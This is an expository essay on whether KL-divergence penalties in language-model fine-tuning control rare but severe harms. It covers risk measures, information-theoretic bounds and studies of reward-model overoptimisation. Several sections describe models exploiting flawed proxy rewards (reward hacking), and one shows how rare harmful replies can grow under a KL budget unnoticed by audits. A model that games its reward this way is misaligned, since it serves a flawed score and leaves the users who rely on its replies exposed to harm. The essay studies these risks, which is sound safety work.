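# Why KL-divergence penalties may not control rare and severe risks in language model fine-tuning

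## How a KL penalty works and what a risk limit requires

Fine-tuning is the stage of training that turns a language model able to continue any text into one that answers requests. Developers commonly do this by scoring the model's answers and training it towards higher scores. Because the scores are imperfect, they usually also penalize the model for moving away from the version they started with. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

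The KL divergence is an average, but many of the harms people fear from a language model are rare, such as a wrong drug dose in one reply out of fifty thousand. Researchers disagree about whether limiting the average also keeps such harms rare. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the penalty measures and what a user might want to limit.

### Fine-tuning on a reward

A language model writes its reply to a prompt one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, and appends it to the reply. It stops when it draws a special token that ends the reply. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over replies for each prompt. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems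 by reward, such a model is called a policy.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the classic procedure into three steps. First, developers train the language model on example answers so that it follows instructions. Second, they collect human judgements of which reply to a prompt is better and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Third, they have the language model reply to a stock of prompts, score the replies with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that established this procedure, used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. A failure that occurs once in a million replies would probably not appear in data of that size.

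The reward model's score is a proxy reward, an approximation of what the designers want that is wrong in places. Training hard to raise the score tends to produce outputs for which the score is wrong. The symptoms Lambert lists include repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in an absurd answer. The starting model mostly did not write like that, so developers try to keep the tuned model close to it. They keep a fixed copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and measure how far the tuned model has moved from it.

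### The divergence and the penalised objective

For a single prompt, the KL divergence between the two models is

KL(tuned ‖ reference) = sum over all replies y of tuned(y) × log( tuned(y) / reference(y) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the reply is under the tuned model than under the reference model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the same quantity as an average over replies that the tuned model itself generates. That form suggests how to estimate it: let the tuned model write, look up the probability of the text under both models, and average the difference of the logs. (Training code uses several such estimators, with pitfalls of their own.)

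Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flowery one 10% of the time, and the tuned model gives each half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.37, so the order matters. The usual penalty puts the tuned model first, which makes it large when the tuned model often writes things the reference model seldom would, and comparatively small when the tuned model drops a habit of the reference model.

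The KL divergence is finite only if the reference model gives positive probability to everything the tuned model can produce (*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, 2026). Language models normally give every token some probability, however tiny, so this condition holds unless a developer cuts off unlikely tokens when sampling.

The full training objective, averaged over prompts, is

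expected reward − b × KL(tuned ‖ reference)

where b is the penalty weight. The policy that maximises it has an exact formula:

best(y) = reference(y) × exp( reward(y) / b ) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into b × log Z minus b times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the distribution best(y). The term b × log Z does not depend on the tuned model, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the objective is highest exactly when the tuned model matches best(y).

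The formula reweights each of the reference model's replies by exp(reward/b). If the flowery answer in the example above earns a reward of 1 and the plain one earns 0, the flowery share rises from 10% to about 12% with b at 5, to 45% with b at 0.5, and to 99.96% with b at 0.1. A reply that the reference model could never write stays impossible at any b. The formula describes an ideal, because a real network cannot represent every distribution and training only approaches the optimum. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the point about representation for its own restricted class of policies.

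Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective but rearranges the formula to express a reply's reward as b times its log likelihood ratio plus a constant. The constant cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can train the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says that the weight b "prices" movement away from the reference, which means b discourages movement but doesn't cap it. At a fixed b, the tuned model moves further as long as the added reward outweighs the added penalty, so a reward model that gives very high scores to some strange reply will move it a long way. Capping the divergence requires setting a budget D and adjusting b to meet it. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 10* of the book's companion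 course that the first work to apply this kind of training to language models took this approach, using a controller that raised b when the measured divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% a step. Most later recipes went back to a small fixed b.

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. According to the same lecture, the 2026 recipes for the agentic models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use no KL penalty to a reference model. The developers of TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, tested a small penalty. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out. However, Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation for training on human preferences as of 2026.

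### From tokens to whole replies

Because a reply's probability is a product over tokens, its log likelihood ratio is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over replies from the tuned model gives the chain rule:

KL of the reply = sum over positions t of the expected KL of the next token at t

The expectation at each position is over the openings that the tuned model has written up to that point. Entesari and colleagues derive the identity for replies of a fixed length, and Tang and Munos state it for replies of random length. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) links the two cases by counting the end-of-reply token as part of the vocabulary. The identity is exact, and it lets training code spread the penalty over the tokens, while the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

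A small KL divergence per token adds up over a long reply. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a reply of 500 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats. The tuned model then assigns each token it generates about 2% more probability than the reference model does, in the geometric mean, which compounds to a factor of about 22,000 over the whole reply. *VeriCache* (2026), a paper on speeding up text generation, makes the general point that if the expected divergence per token never falls below some fixed positive amount, the total grows at least in proportion to length. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens at the same 0.02 nats per token reaches 1,000 nats. A reported KL figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per reply.

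To see how large 10 nats is, suppose a policy samples from the reference model but discards every reply outside a chosen set. If the set has probability p under the reference model, the policy's divergence is exactly log(1/p). A divergence of 10 nats therefore allows a policy that always answers from a set the reference model hits about once in 22,000 tries. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses the same scale for sampling, where keeping the best k of N replies counts as log(N/k) nats.

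A single KL figure from a training run usually combines several averages. KL divergence is by definition an average over replies, so a reply with a huge likelihood ratio counts only in proportion to how often the tuned model writes it. Developers often also divide by length, which averages over tokens, and there is good evidence that this average is unrepresentative of most tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL. More than 83% of token positions showed almost no change under one training method, and more than 98% under another. Yet replacing a small fraction of the token choices in the untuned model's text with the tuned model's choices recovered the gains from training. Ordinary training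 on example answers spread its changes much more widely, so the sparsity depends on the training method.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) measured this concentration, also on mathematical text, and found that the 5% of tokens where the model was least sure what to write next accounted for 49.9% of the total change in log-probability. If 10 nats were split the same way across a 500-token reply, 25 tokens would account for 5 nats, or 0.2 nats each, which is ten times the reported average.

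The KL penalty also averages divergence over prompts, so a model that diverges by 2 nats on nine prompts in ten and by 82 nats on the tenth has an average divergence of 10 nats. This average covers only the training prompts, which may not resemble what users send.

### What a user may want limited

A risk limit starts from a loss, meaning a number for how bad a reply is. It also needs a population of prompts, a rule for boiling the spread of losses down to one figure, and a risk tolerance which that figure must not exceed. Much of the trouble lies in the rule. There are at least four candidates:

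- The average loss over all replies.
- The probability of one specified event, such as a reply containing working malware. This equals the average loss if the event costs 1 and everything else costs 0, so a method that limits averages can limit it too, provided someone has named the event in advance.
- A quantile of loss. The 95% quantile is the smallest loss that at least 95% of replies do not exceed. Finance calls it value at risk.
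- Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss within the worst share s of cases.

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat the mean, value at risk and CVaR as one family because each is a weighted average of quantiles. The mean weights all quantiles equally, value at risk puts all the weight on one quantile, and CVaR spreads the weight evenly over the worst share s.

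They can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a rare-disaster policy produces 100 replies, of which 95 have a loss of 0, four have a loss of 1, and one has a loss of 50. Its total loss is 54, so its mean loss is 0.54. Under a frequent-nuisance policy, 54 replies have a loss of 1 and 46 have a loss of 0.

| Measure | Rare disaster | Frequent nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.54 | 0.54 |
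| Probability of a loss of 50 | 1% | 0% |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 1 |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10.8 | 1 |

The two policies have the same mean loss. The 95% quantile is more misleading because it is lower for the rare-disaster policy, which makes that policy look safer. The loss of 50 doesn't affect even the 99% quantile, and neither quantile would change if that loss were 5,000. Chen and colleagues make the general point that quantiles understate tail risk because they don't account for losses beyond the quantile. CVaR averages the five worst replies, which gives (50 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 10.8 for the rare-disaster policy and correctly ranks it as the riskier one.

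CVaR is the average loss over the worst share s of replies. People often describe it as the average of the losses at or beyond the quantile, but the two can differ when many replies have exactly the quantile loss. For the rare-disaster policy, the 95% quantile is 0 and every reply has a loss of at least 0, so the second definition averages over all replies and gives the plain mean of 0.54. Loss distributions that concentrate probability on single values are normal when the data are a finite sample, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, a standard reference from finance, derives CVaR's properties for them.

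The penalised objective contains an expected proxy reward and a distance from the reference model, but none of the four measures. Deriving a risk limit from a KL figure therefore requires a further argument. That argument must start from how often the reference model causes the loss, then bound how much more often the tuned model could cause it.

Expected reward is no substitute for a risk limit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on the average reward may miss rare but severe toxic outputs, for the same reason that the mean did not reveal the disaster in the table.

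### Light and heavy tails

How much the choice of measure matters depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A quantity has a light tail if its chance of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential, and a heavy tail if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, a loss that exceeds x with probability exp(−x) has a light tail, and one that exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x above 1) has a heavy tail. The chance of exceeding 10 is about 1 in 22,000 for the light-tailed loss and 1 in 100 for the heavy-tailed one. The chance of exceeding 100 is below 1 in 10⁴³ for the light-tailed loss and 1 in 10,000 for the heavy-tailed one.

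The two losses also differ in the gap between a quantile and the average loss beyond it. With the exponential loss, the average of all losses above a threshold t is t + 1, so a high quantile is close to the average loss beyond it. With the 1/x² loss, the average above t is 2t, so the gap is t and grows with the threshold.

The distinction also applies to rewards. The number Z in the formula for the best policy is the reference model's average of exp(reward / b). If the reward has a heavy upper tail under the reference model, that average is infinite for every b, and the penalised objective has no finite maximum. In practice, a model with a length limit can write only finitely many replies, so Z is finite, but a few extremely high rewards can still account for most of it.

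### The claim in dispute

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in the abstract of *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* that most methods use KL divergence to restrain the tuned model, but that this "may not be sufficient" in applications that need tight risk control. They make this hedged claim to motivate their own method, Ra-DPO, which builds a risk measure into DPO.

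The risk to be controlled could be drift from the reference model or harm to people. Zhang and colleagues mostly mean drift. They object that a training objective built on expected return ignores everything about the reward distribution except its mean, and so cannot guarantee a low risk of straying from the reference model. A hospital or a bank would more likely mean the risk of a harmful reply. A model can drift far without hurting anyone, for example by adopting a new style, and it can cause harm without drifting if the reference model was already harmful. Mathematics can largely settle whether a KL limit allows large drift on a few replies, because that is a question about likelihood ratios, but whether the limit allows harm also depends on the reference model and the loss.

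## The view that a KL penalty is adequate under stated conditions

The first argument for the penalty is that, without it, the optimal policy for a model trained only to maximise reward is to give the single highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that a better reward model would not prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would answer every request for a poem with the same excellent poem. Researchers have seen milder versions in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where models trained on reward alone became repetitive and less fluent.

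### The penalty as part of the target

With the penalty, the ideal policy is reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/b) / Z. Korbak and colleagues observe that this is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(reward/b) is the evidence, and the ideal policy is the posterior. Training moves the model towards that posterior by reducing the KL divergence between the two, which statisticians call variational inference. The penalty therefore helps define the goal of training, because without it the ideal policy would no longer include the prior.

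The weight b sets how strongly the evidence counts. If the rewards span a range R, the exact posterior can't raise the probability of any reply by more than a factor of exp(R/b). This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on an average, but it holds only if the reward is bounded and the model reaches the posterior. Reward models usually end in a layer that can output any number, so they have no built-in bound.

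The Bayesian reading also covers absolute rules. Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that must never curse. The target is then the reference model with every cursing reply removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. If the reference model curses in a share p of its replies, the target's divergence from it is log(1/(1 − p)), which is 0.01 nats if 1% of replies contain cursing and 0.00002 nats if one in 50,000 does. Removing a rare harm adds very little KL penalty, so the penalty hardly hinders safety training. It doesn't help either, because keeping the harm adds no penalty, so the reward has to identify the harm.

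That dependence on the reward is the main weakness that Korbak and colleagues concede. They add that the people whose judgements train a reward model often disagree. In two well-known projects, annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Their framework separates two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target and approximating the right one badly. A penalty can't fix the first, because a posterior built on false evidence is wrong however carefully the developer computes it.

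Bayes' rule also explains why a reply the reference model could never write stays impossible, because a prior probability of zero stays zero. A limit on KL divergence therefore rules out such replies, but a limit on total variation, which Cohen and colleagues compare with KL, does not. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event, so under a limit of 0.01, up to 1% of the tuned model's replies could be ones the reference model never writes.

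This helps little in practice, because an unmodified reference model gives every token a nonzero probability. A developer can set some probabilities to zero by blocking certain tokens or withholding a tool, but if the block also applies to the tuned model, it protects the user with or without a penalty.

### A ceiling on the change in any average

Korbak and colleagues also admitted that their account did not explain why the average reward tends to grow in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training on human preferences. A short derivation shows why it can't grow faster than this, at least for well-behaved rewards.

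Since the penalised objective is highest at the posterior, where it equals b × log Z, for every policy and every positive b,

expected reward − b × KL(tuned ‖ reference) ≤ b × log Z

where Z is the reference model's average of exp(reward/b). This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Now measure the reward from its mean under the reference model, so that the mean is zero, and suppose that it is sub-Gaussian with scale 1. This means that the reference model's average of exp(t × reward) is at most exp(t²/2) for every t, which holds when the tails are no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution. Setting t = 1/b makes b × log Z at most 1/(2b). A policy with divergence D therefore has an average reward of at most

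b × D + 1/(2b)

The inequality holds for every b, whatever weight the developer used in training, so we can choose the b that gives the lowest ceiling. This is b = 1/√(2D), which gives a ceiling of √(2D), or σ × √(2D) for a reward with scale σ.

A KL divergence of half a nat can thus raise the mean reward by at most 1, 2 nats by at most 2, and 8 nats by at most 4. Mroueh (2024) proves this bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* and stresses that no algorithm can beat it. Mroueh and Nitsure keep the bound in a later version under the same title. It can't be tightened in general, because if the reward is normally distributed with scale 1, shifting its mean by m produces a KL divergence of exactly m²/2 nats, which meets the bound.

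The best argument for this view is that the bound limits both increases and decreases in the average of any quantity. When a loss replaces the reward, the average loss can rise by at most σ × √(2D), where σ is now the scale of the loss. This holds even if the proxy reward is poor and the model has exploited it heavily, as long as the divergence is at most D.

This ceiling depends on how light the reward's tails are, though. For "sub-gamma" rewards, whose tails are somewhat heavier, Mroueh adds a term c × D to the ceiling, where c is a constant that describes the tail. With σ and c both 1, the largest possible rise is 4 instead of 2 at 2 nats, and 14.5 instead of 4.5 at 10 nats. This method gives no finite ceiling for tails heavier than exponential. Kwa and colleagues similarly distinguish light-tailed from heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward, and their theorems are reassuring when the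 errors are light-tailed.

### What best-of-n sampling costs

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to see what a given number of nats can buy. The developer draws n replies from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so give each reply its percentile u among all the replies the reference model might write. Under the reference model u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such numbers has density n × u^(n−1), which is also the likelihood ratio. Averaging its logarithm over the selected replies gives

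KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For large n, this is about one nat less than the rougher estimate of log n. The table compares it with the upper bound on the mean reward and with the actual gain when rewards are standard normal.

| n | Divergence (nats) | Ceiling on gain in mean reward | Actual gain, normal rewards | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 16 |
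| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.47 | 4.27 | 60,000 |

Researchers quoted this formula as exact for years, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and earns a reward for 1. However large n gets, the best-of-n policy can do no more than always output 1, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to draw the same reply twice, because its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely reply. This condition usually holds for long answers but not for one-word answers. Treating the formula as exact overstates the divergence, so the mistake is harmless from a safety standpoint.

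The last column matters more to such a person. The selected reply is one of n draws from the reference model, so an event with probability p under that model has a probability of at most n × p after selection. With n at 16, the probability of a disaster can rise from 1 in 50,000 to at most 1 in 3,125. This bound comes from the selection procedure, so another policy with the same 1.84 nats of divergence may not satisfy it.

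### Errors on improbable replies

The Donsker–Varadhan ceiling covers every policy within the budget, including policies that no training run would find. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines what training does find when the reward is wrong about some replies. Its answer gives defenders of the KL penalty another reason not to worry, one that doesn't rely on a penalty.

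The analysis covers a simplified case with one prompt, a finite list of replies, and rewards between −1 and 1. The policy is a "linear softmax", which describes each reply by a fixed list of features and computes its probability from a weighted sum of them. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected proxy reward in continuous time, with no KL term. In this setting, a reply's effect on its own score is proportional to its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the current average. A reply with a probability of one in a million therefore has very little effect on its own score, even if its proxy reward is far too high.

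Their theorem compares two runs from the same starting point, one on the true reward and one on a proxy that is wrong only about a certain set of replies. The two policies differ by at most ε in total variation until time T, provided that the set's starting probability is no more than

2ε / (Δ × exp(10 × B² × T))

Here Δ is the largest error in the reward and B is the length of the longest feature vector. Time is roughly the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

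Because of the exponential, this guarantee holds only for a short time. With B = 1, the largest possible error Δ = 2, and ε = 0.01, it holds until T = 1 only if the misjudged replies start with a combined probability below about one in 2 million, and until T = 2 only if they start below about one in 49 billion. If they start at one in 50,000, it stops holding at T = 0.62. By then, a policy that chooses between a reply worth 1 and a reply worth −1, starting from even odds and with unrelated features of length 1, chooses the better reply only about 65% of the time. The guarantee therefore ends before the model has learned much.

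The theorem is a worst-case result, so it must cover improbable replies that share features with rewarded ones and become more probable along with them. Real errors may stay harmless for far longer. But ε is a loose bound for anyone who can tolerate little risk, since a total variation of 0.01 allows one reply in a hundred to change. Keeping the total variation to one in 50,000 until T = 1 would require the misjudged replies to start at a probability of around one in a billion.

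Shang and colleagues also reasoned that if errors on improbable replies hardly matter, a test of a reward model should count them less. To check this, they trained four language models with 13 reward models and compared how well different test scores predicted the results. Weighting the errors by probability did not consistently help. They conclude that errors on improbable replies were not the main reason accuracy tests predict training results poorly, at least for those models and that data. The theorem remains a plausible account of early training, but these results provide little evidence about a full-length run.

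### What experiments found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard measurement of how far a model can safely move from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed too many measurements to afford human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They optimised language models against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

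The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and g and h for constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: d × (g − h × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (g − h × log d)

The first curve peaks at d = g/(2h) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The second peaks at d = exp(g/h − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance.

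These curves tie the damage to the divergence, which seems to favor a KL penalty, but when Gao and colleagues tried different penalty weights, the gold score at a given divergence did not improve. The penalty made the run settle earlier, much like stopping it early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They ran all their other experiments without the penalty, but warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings.

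Lambert states the opposite in his textbook, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, but he cites no measurement. Gao and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, even with its caveat. It suggests that the benefit comes from limiting the divergence, and that a developer who monitors the divergence and stops training in time would do about as well as one who uses a penalty.

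Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar algorithms. The formula fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. So removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

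*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues could not determine. In its model, where rewards are independent and normally distributed, the gain in true reward is at most σ√(2 min(D, L)), where D is the divergence budget and L is a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data therefore justifies raising the budget by at most about 0.7 nats, and any divergence beyond that brings no guaranteed improvement.

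They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0% against 99.2%), so the exact form is less certain than the general pattern of slowly diminishing returns. Their policies also selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model, and they leave tests on trained policies to future work.

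Separate evidence shows that divergence tracks the loss of old abilities. Lambert describes a study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the KL divergence, measured only on the new task's prompts, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much models forgot earlier tasks. The study put the reference model first in the divergence, the reverse of the usual penalty, but it still supports the general idea that models that stay close to the reference keep their earlier abilities.

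It is more doubtful that a KL penalty is the best safeguard. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accept that a reward model is most accurate near the model whose replies it was trained on, but note that keeping the policy close to that model limits what it can learn. They penalised steep gradients instead, which steers training towards policies whose score changes little when the model changes slightly. This beat a KL penalty in their tests on human preferences and on mathematics. Their theory does not rule out a region where the reward is both flat and wrong. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a bad proxy reward without repairing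 it.

### The conditions the view needs

The first condition is that the total divergence is small. Suppose a user will accept a rise of 0.5 in the average of a loss with scale 1. The bound guarantees this limit only if the divergence over the whole reply is at most 0.125 nats. For a reply of 500 tokens, that is 0.00025 nats per token, which leaves very little room for learning. At 10 nats, the bound allows a rise of 4.5 times the scale of the loss, which is too loose for most users with a strict limit.

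The reference model must also be safe, because every result here measures change from that model. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning runs that had begun to over-optimise, explains the failure of KL penalties partly by noting that a model can collapse onto a few "shortcut" behaviours without a high penalty if the reference model already has them. If the reference model takes some shortcut in 5% of its replies, a tuned model that always takes it has moved by only log 20, or about 3 nats.

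The loss needs light tails, and for rare events its scale σ can be much larger than its standard deviation. Suppose the loss is 1 when a one-in-50,000 disaster happens and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is about 0.0045, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.21. With a KL budget of 0.02 nats, the bound then allows the probability of disaster to rise to roughly 4%. The bound is loose for such events, so the probability wouldn't necessarily rise that far, but the Donsker–Varadhan argument is not enough to guarantee a tolerance of one in 10,000 at that budget.

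For a KL penalty to be adequate, the user has to care mainly about averages. A company that tunes a summariser for tone may be in that position, if a bad summary wastes a minute of a reader's time and no summary can do much more harm. Both the theory and the experiments support using the penalty in such cases. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) gives a further reason to keep it, which is that the penalty makes it easier to certify from data that a model has learned what its training aimed at. The paper also notes that the penalty does not keep every token's likelihood ratio within set limits.

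This evidence is much less useful to a hospital worried about one wrong dose in 50,000 replies, because Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and the study of DPO all tracked mean scores or win rates. A training run that improved the typical reply but made one in 10,000 dangerous could look like a success in all three.

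## The view that an average divergence leaves rare events too free

Suppose the reference model gives a dangerous reply once in a million tries. Any divergence budget D sets an exact ceiling on how common that reply can become after fine-tuning, and at 1 nat the ceiling is 9.5%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that when people query a model billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. At a billion replies a day, fine-tuning within that 1-nat budget could raise the number of dangerous replies from 1,000 a day to 95 million.

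### The ceiling on a rare event

Sort all possible replies into two groups, those that count as the event and those that don't. The reference model gives the first group a total probability of p, and the tuned model gives it q. Comparing only these totals discards detail about individual replies, and discarding detail can never increase a KL divergence (this is the data-processing inequality). A policy within the budget must therefore satisfy

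q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

and the ceiling is the largest q that does.

A policy can always reach this ceiling by multiplying the probability of every reply in the event by q/p and that of every other reply by (1 − q)/(1 − p). *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) gives a short proof that only such two-level policies need to be considered. Replacing any policy's likelihood ratios with their averages inside and outside the event leaves q unchanged and can't raise the divergence. The paper is about classifiers facing shifted data, but the proof works for any two probability distributions.

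For an event with p at one in a million, the ceilings are as follows.

| Budget for the whole reply (nats) | Per token, 500-token reply | Largest possible q | Growth over p | Approximation D / log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.16% | 1,600 times | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 1.2% | 12,000 times | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.002 | 9.5% | 95,000 times | 7.2% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 76% | 760,000 times | 72% |

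The numbers are so high because the KL divergence takes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and weights it by how often the tuned model produces the event. Raising the event's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred multiplies it by 10,000. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, and the tuned model produces the event in 1% of replies, so the event contributes 0.092 nats. The slight drop in the probability of everything else subtracts 0.01. The total is 0.08 nats, less than 1% of a 10-nat budget.

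The last column of the table comes from letting p shrink towards zero. With D fixed, q has to shrink too, since otherwise q × log(1/p) would eventually exceed D. The remaining terms then vanish, so q is close to D / log(1/p). Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove this rate, and remark that KL limits allow rare events to be amplified much more than limits on the stricter divergences they study. At practical values the approximation is too low, by more than half at 0.01 nats, so a user with a strict limit needs to solve the full inequality.

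The logarithm also means that a safer reference model lowers the ceiling very little. At 1 nat, the ceiling is 22% when p is one in a thousand, 9.5% at one in a million, 5.9% at one in a billion and 4.3% at one in a trillion. Making the event a million times rarer in the reference model, from one in a million to one in a trillion, would only roughly halve the ceiling.

There are simpler bounds for people who don't want to solve an equation. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives q ≤ (D + log 2) / log(1/p), which is always valid but crude for small budgets. At 0.01 nats it allows 5.1%, over 30 times the true ceiling. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) gives a bound with an adjustable positive number w:

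q ≤ ( D + log(1 + p × (exp(w) − 1)) ) / w

Any w gives a valid bound, and the best w gives the exact ceiling. For a KL divergence of 0.01 nats and a p of one in a million, the best w is 7.36.

The exact ceiling is tighter than the bound from the Donsker–Varadhan argument for light-tailed losses. For a disaster with p at one in 50,000 and a budget of 0.02 nats, the ceiling is 0.45%, compared with about 4% from that argument. This is still 45 times a tolerance of one in 10,000. To guarantee that tolerance from the divergence alone, the budget for a whole reply would have to be about 0.00008 nats. I doubt any useful fine-tuning could stay within that budget.

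A KL limit does protect against events that are rare enough. Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan (2015), in *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors*, used a bound of this kind for an algorithm that finds communities in networks. The algorithm's probability of failure, p, shrinks exponentially as the network grows, so log(1/p) grows as fast as the divergence they want to tolerate, and failures stay rare even when the data come from a somewhat different distribution. For a language model, keeping an event below 1% under a KL limit of 10 nats requires the event's original probability to be about 10⁻⁴³⁷, which no test could confirm. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* draws replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them, and it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Plain sampling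 would usually find no harmful replies, so this is a large improvement, but it is still hundreds of orders of magnitude short of what the KL limit requires.

These figures describe what a budget permits, not what training will produce. When a model has moved 10 nats from its reference, changes in tone, length and formatting may account for nearly all of that divergence, and the model may give the dangerous reply less often than before. But a developer can't tell from the measured divergence whether the dangerous reply has become more or less common, because a 10,000-fold increase in its frequency would account for only 0.08 of the 10 nats.

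### The second average

The ceiling above assumes a budget for a single prompt, but the usual training objective also averages over prompts, as written in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025).

With an average divergence of 0.1 nats, the tuned model could match the reference model exactly on 999 prompts in a thousand and diverge by 100 nats on the last one. By the log(1/p) formula given earlier, which *Upper tails for arithmetic progressions revisited* (2024) also proves, it takes 92.1 nats to make a reply with p = 10⁻⁴⁰ certain. The tuned model could therefore respond to that last prompt every time with a reply that the reference model would in effect never have given.

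Averaging over prompts adds little to the total harm that the budget allows, but it changes who gets the bad replies. If the bad reply follows one prompt in a thousand, 0.1% of all replies are bad, and the ceiling for an equally improbable pair of prompt and reply is about the same. But if that prompt is a question about dosing for a rare disease, the same patients could get the wrong answer every time, while an audit of typical prompts would find nothing wrong. An audit of 250 random prompts would miss the affected one 78% of the time.

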